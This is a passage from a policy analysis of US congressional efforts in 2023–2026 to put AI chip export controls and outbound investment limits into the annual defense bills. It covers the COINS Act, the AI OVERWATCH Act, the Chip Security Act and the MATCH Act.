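The negotiators do not seem to have given a public reason for removing the measure, and it is unclear which of them insisted on it. The administration's known objections were about trade policy. It would have had trouble arguing that the measure didn't belong in the defense bill, because it was asking the same negotiators to add an override of state AI laws, which had a much weaker connection to defense.

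### The investment limits, 2023 to 2025

The investment limits had already failed twice. On July 25, 2023, the Senate voted 91–6 to amend the fiscal 2024 defense bill with a proposal by Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat. The proposal would have required Americans to notify the Treasury Department of certain investments in Chinese AI, semiconductors and other sensitive technology, without banning any of them. Congress left it out of the final act that December. Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who then chaired House Financial Services, had opposed it because he preferred sanctions on particular Chinese companies to rules for whole industries.

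President Biden meanwhile ordered his own program on August 9, 2023. The Treasury Department published the final rule in November 2024, and it took effect on January 2, 2025, as WireScreen's *The COINS Act and the New Era of Outbound Investment Controls* recounts. The rule banned some investments outright, so it was stricter than the amendment Congress had dropped. But a later president could cancel it, and supporters still wanted a statute.

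In December 2024, congressional leaders put investment limits into a year-end spending bill. Trump, then president-elect, and Elon Musk attacked the whole bill, and Congress passed a much shorter one without the limits.

Cornyn tried again in 2025 with an amendment that combined sanctions on Chinese companies and rules for whole industries, the two approaches that had divided Congress in 2023. The Senate adopted it by voice vote on October 9. In the House, Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican on the Financial Services Committee, sponsored the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The negotiators settled on a revised version of Barr's bill. They changed many of its definitions, apparently to match the Treasury rule, according to Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025).

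MeriTalk reported that the compromise text containing the COINS Act ran to more than 3,000 pages. *NDAA Puts China 'On Notice,' Lawmaker Says* (Allen, 2025) quotes a post in which Barr wrote, "Beijing is officially on notice." Trump signed the act into law on December 18.

### What the investment law does

The existing Treasury program covers investments in companies linked to China that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. The new law adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, according to Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025). It also extends the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela only while Nicolás Maduro's government is in power, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

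The program bans some deals and requires only notice to the Treasury Department for others. Under the 2024 rule, an American venture fund cannot buy a stake in a Chinese company developing an AI model if training the model takes more than 10^25 computing operations. If training takes between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, the fund can invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing the deal. The rule also bans investment in AI meant for military use or mass surveillance, however small the model.

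The new law allows but does not require the Treasury Department to ban deals, as the DealLawyers.com post *Outbound Investment* (2025) explains. The department must, however, require notification. Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* therefore concluded that the new rules could be broader or narrower than the old ones. Congress still made a permanent framework more likely.

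Americans can generally still buy publicly traded securities, unless the purchase gives them more than the standard protections of a minority shareholder, according to McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act*. The president can exempt activities in the national interest. The law also requires the Treasury Department to offer advisory opinions to companies unsure how the rules apply.

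Congress authorized up to $150 million for the program, but the Treasury Department had requested less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The law expires after seven years, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), so Congress will have to return to the subject.

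The Treasury Department has until March 13, 2027, to issue the new regulations, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The 2024 rule stays in force until then, and Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* still described it as the governing rule. As of that review, the added countries and technologies had not yet changed what investors could legally do.

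### Why only the investment limits became law

The years of negotiation helped the investment limits mainly by leaving less to argue about. By late 2025, investors had been complying with a Treasury program for almost a year. The COINS Act mostly wrote that program into statute, while the GAIN AI Act would have created an untested system.

The committees were also closer to agreement on investment. In 2023 the chair of House Financial Services stood in the way, but in 2025 a member of that committee sponsored the bill that the negotiators adopted. Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, was one of the four committee leaders whose agreement is customary, and she supported the chip measure. It is less clear whether the Republican chairs of Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, which handles export controls in the House, ever agreed to it.

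The most important difference between the two measures was probably how the White House treated them. Trump had kept Biden's investment program and said in a February 2025 memorandum that he would consider expanding it. The COINS Act left his administration free to decide which investments to ban. The GAIN AI Act would have forced the Commerce Department to refuse licenses for sales that the president might want to allow. White House support was not enough by itself to get a measure into the bill, however, since the housing package had the president's backing and failed in the same negotiations.

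Industry opposition to the chip provision was also more concentrated. Nvidia sells most of the chips at issue and stood to lose a great deal of revenue. The cost of the investment limits was spread across many funds and companies, which had already adjusted to similar rules and kept most of their exceptions.

The investment limits also had a stronger case for inclusion in the defense bill than the GAIN AI Act, because by 2025 the Senate had held a recorded vote on them and Treasury had completed a full rulemaking with public comment. The GAIN AI Act addressed an equally serious security question, but its sponsors were still working out basic definitions a month after the Senate passed it. Banks, who sits on the Banking Committee, was still urging Congress to pass the separate bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026).

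## AI measures and the fiscal 2027 bill, June to December 2026

Chip export controls returned to the defense bill in July 2026, when senators added three export control bills to their version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. By December 3, congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to keep all three in the compromise text. Negotiators had apparently not published that text by December 7, so the final wording was still uncertain.

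The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of the most powerful AI chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips after they leave the United States, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips. All three would bind private companies and rely on the Commerce Department for enforcement, as the GAIN AI Act would have done a year earlier.

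### July to November

The Chinese government quickly denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own defense bill the same month by only 216–212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A close vote at this stage is weak evidence of how the final vote will go, since the House also divided over its first fiscal 2026 bill and then approved the compromise by a wide margin.

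The Senate was further behind. The full chamber had not passed a version by mid-October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. At that point, the chip measures had less formal support on the Senate floor than the GAIN AI Act had in October 2025. The Senate had accepted that act by unanimous consent, but negotiators still dropped it.

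Nvidia and its rival AMD sought the same result again by lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Senator Warren warned that company profits could override national security, and she pressed Trump to confirm that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not be at the negotiating table. When Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, Warren, Senate Minority Leader Charles Schumer and Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference to pressure him over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

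The meeting with Xi shows why a statute matters even if the president currently agrees with its contents. A president who controls chip licenses can offer them to China in exchange for something else, unless Congress bans the sales. People who trust the president to bargain well will see this limit as a drawback, while Democrats such as Warren probably see it as one of the ban's main benefits.

In November, questions about Nvidia's compliance with export controls greatly increased support for the bills. US authorities had been investigating a Singapore-based company for possible violations. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). By then, Republicans were trying to include limits in the final defense bill. In *The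 Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Senator Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, also leads this bill. It would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern. If the ban took effect in December 2026, it would last until at least June 2028.

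This rule is much simpler than the one Banks proposed in 2025. It does not depend on whether American buyers want the chips, so nobody has to define a backlog or find out how long startups are waiting. It is also less open to the earlier complaint about protectionism, since it singles out chips by how powerful they are.

Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, the most advanced chip the administration had allowed Nvidia to sell to China, with sales approved case by case. Trump has repeatedly said he supports keeping Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips out of China, according to *Congress Moves Toward Tighter Limits on AI Chip Sales to China*, an Arabic-language report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The ban would therefore mostly turn the president's stated policy into law.

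The measure would probably cost Nvidia little at first. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped its licensed H200 sales, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The measure would cost Nvidia more later if a president wanted to reopen the market and the law prevented that.

The bill would give Congress 30 days to block a license for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Unless the final text works differently, this window would mainly delay sales and make them public. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in INS v. Chadha, Congress has not been able to overturn an executive decision by resolution unless the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber override his veto. Congress has long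 had a similar review period for arms sales. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

The bill's limits on remote access could matter more. Suppose a data center in Malaysia legally imports 10,000 Blackwell chips and rents them to a Chinese company, which uses them over the internet to train a model. A ban on shipments to China wouldn't prevent this, because no chips go there, yet the company gets most of the benefit of buying them. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supports the provisions meant to close this gap. The Commerce Department took a first step in November with a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from accessing groups of chips large enough to train advanced models.

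### The Chip Security Act

An export license controls where a chip goes first but does much less to stop the buyer from quietly shipping it on to China. Faisal writes that the Chip Security Act would require companies that export advanced AI chips to track the chips' locations or monitor inventories under Commerce Department rules.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server in a known place. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves less, because the network may be congested, and a smuggler can disconnect a chip so that it doesn't reply. But officials would then know from the missing reply which chips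 to ask about.

Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that the tracking technology was untested and might not be technically feasible. But on November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The requirement covers "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. This weakens the claim that tracking can't be done, at least when the customer cooperates. It doesn't show whether tracking would work against a determined smuggler.

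### The MATCH Act

China can also try to make its own advanced chips, but it needs foreign machines to do so. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print tiny patterns on silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron of Japan makes other chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act would restrict what such companies can sell to China and what maintenance they can do there.

American officials would first negotiate with the main allied governments, which would have 150 days to align their controls, or until about mid-May 2027 if the period began in mid-December. After that, the administration would have to apply US controls beyond American borders. The United States already claims authority over some foreign-made goods that rely on American technology, but using it against an ally's companies is likely to cause more friction than an agreement would.

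The equipment makers won a concession in the talks. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the revised version would let them do so with US permission. These machines need regular maintenance, so a ban could have reduced China's existing production as well as its future purchases. Under the revised version, the administration could approve nearly every request or almost none. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has much more to lose immediately than Nvidia does.

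### Scott's approval and Huang's testimony

On December 3, Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chair, agreed to let the three bills into the compromise text. Al-Eqtisadiah cited people familiar with the talks who said he was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed and described the changes to the bills as minor. In 2025, it was unclear whether the Senate Banking chair ever accepted the GAIN AI Act. This time, Scott's approval removed a possible objection under the four-corners custom, and Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported all three bills.

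Scott gave his approval shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang. Two House committees had interviewed Huang two days earlier. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports. Warren accused him of lying about how much he knew. She also argued for the Chip Security Act, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

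At the hearing, Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill with much the same aim the year before, and that Huang had called that bill harmful to the United States. Huang answered that he did not remember saying so and did not know the bill's details.

The White House had not publicly supported the three bills at that point. Its officials often seek final changes while negotiators reconcile the House and Senate bills, and in 2025 they and Nvidia got the GAIN AI Act removed. By December 3 the chip bills were mostly past that stage. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain.

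Trump could still veto the defense bill, but he would be rejecting a ban on Blackwell sales that he says he favors, along with everything else in the bill. If the compromise passed by margins like those of 2025, both chambers would have the two-thirds needed to override him. He would have a better chance of getting looser wording on the parts that limit his discretion, such as the review of other licenses.

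On December 7, Scott was still cautious, saying on Fox News that three major bills could accompany the next legislation Congress passed and the president signed, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). He was also seeking testimony from Nvidia's board.

### The argument for a "clean" bill

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, wanted Congress to leave such measures out. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) called for a defense bill that would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. A "clean" bill has no unrelated or disputed riders.

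His concern about the industry is an argument against the policy and would apply equally to a separate export control bill. Someone who thinks the controls are wise could still want to keep them out of the NDAA for other reasons. Members who oppose only the MATCH Act could not vote against it separately, and they would probably have just days to read the final wording. This is a real drawback because the 150-day deadline for allies and the rules on remote access are complicated.

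The sponsors mainly answered that the problem was urgent and the support was broad. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Banks as saying the hearing with Huang had "made the case about why we have to pass that legislation now". He called it the most bipartisan hearing he had ever been part of. He also said Republican Senators McCormick, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska had export control measures in the defense bill.

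Banks also cited a poll, saying that over 60% of Americans opposed sending the highest-end chips to China. The poll, from the Ronald Reagan Institute, found that 57% favored strictly limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% were against it. The figure above 60% came from a broader question, in which 64% wanted chip trade policy to prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage and 24% preferred to let American companies sell abroad. Either result shows that the policy is popular, but neither bears on whether it belongs in the defense bill.

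The sponsors could make a better argument from the calendar. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not become law by then expire. If the controls were dropped from the NDAA in December, their supporters would almost certainly have to introduce them again in a new Congress, with different members after the November midterms. That is a good reason to use the defense bill if the committees have already worked out the policy, but a weaker one if they are still settling basic terms, as the sponsors of the GAIN AI Act were in 2025.

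The chip bills were also more closely tied to defense than most riders, since their main purpose is to limit China's military use of AI. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, so a rule against all such measures would have excluded the statute that authorizes today's chip controls.

### Other riders and the override of state AI laws

Senators also sought an antitrust exemption for AI, which would let companies make some agreements that antitrust law forbids between competitors. Depending on its terms, the exemption could help AI developers cooperate on safety, limit competition, or both. The Judiciary committees normally handle antitrust law, so Scott's approval of the chip bills would not satisfy the committee leaders responsible for the exemption.

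The House added another outside measure to its defense bill, S. 1383, which it had earlier used to carry the SAVE America Act. That act would require people to prove their citizenship when registering to vote and has no connection to AI or the armed forces. Democrats strongly oppose it and have enough Senate seats to block the defense bill, so negotiators would have had good reason to drop the measure. The chip bills, by contrast, gave Democrats such as Warren a reason to vote for the compromise.

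Supporters of overriding state AI laws had meanwhile turned to separate legislation. In June 2026, Representative Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would limit state AI laws for three years and create federal duties in exchange. Those duties at least partly addressed the objection that Senator Schatz and others had raised in 2025.

There is no clear sign that anyone tried to add that draft, or another version of preemption, to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. A late attempt would have faced much the same problem as in 2025, when Rogers objected that the committee leaders had not agreed. Having Trahan, a Democrat, as co-author makes such an agreement more plausible, but she could not consent for the senior Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.
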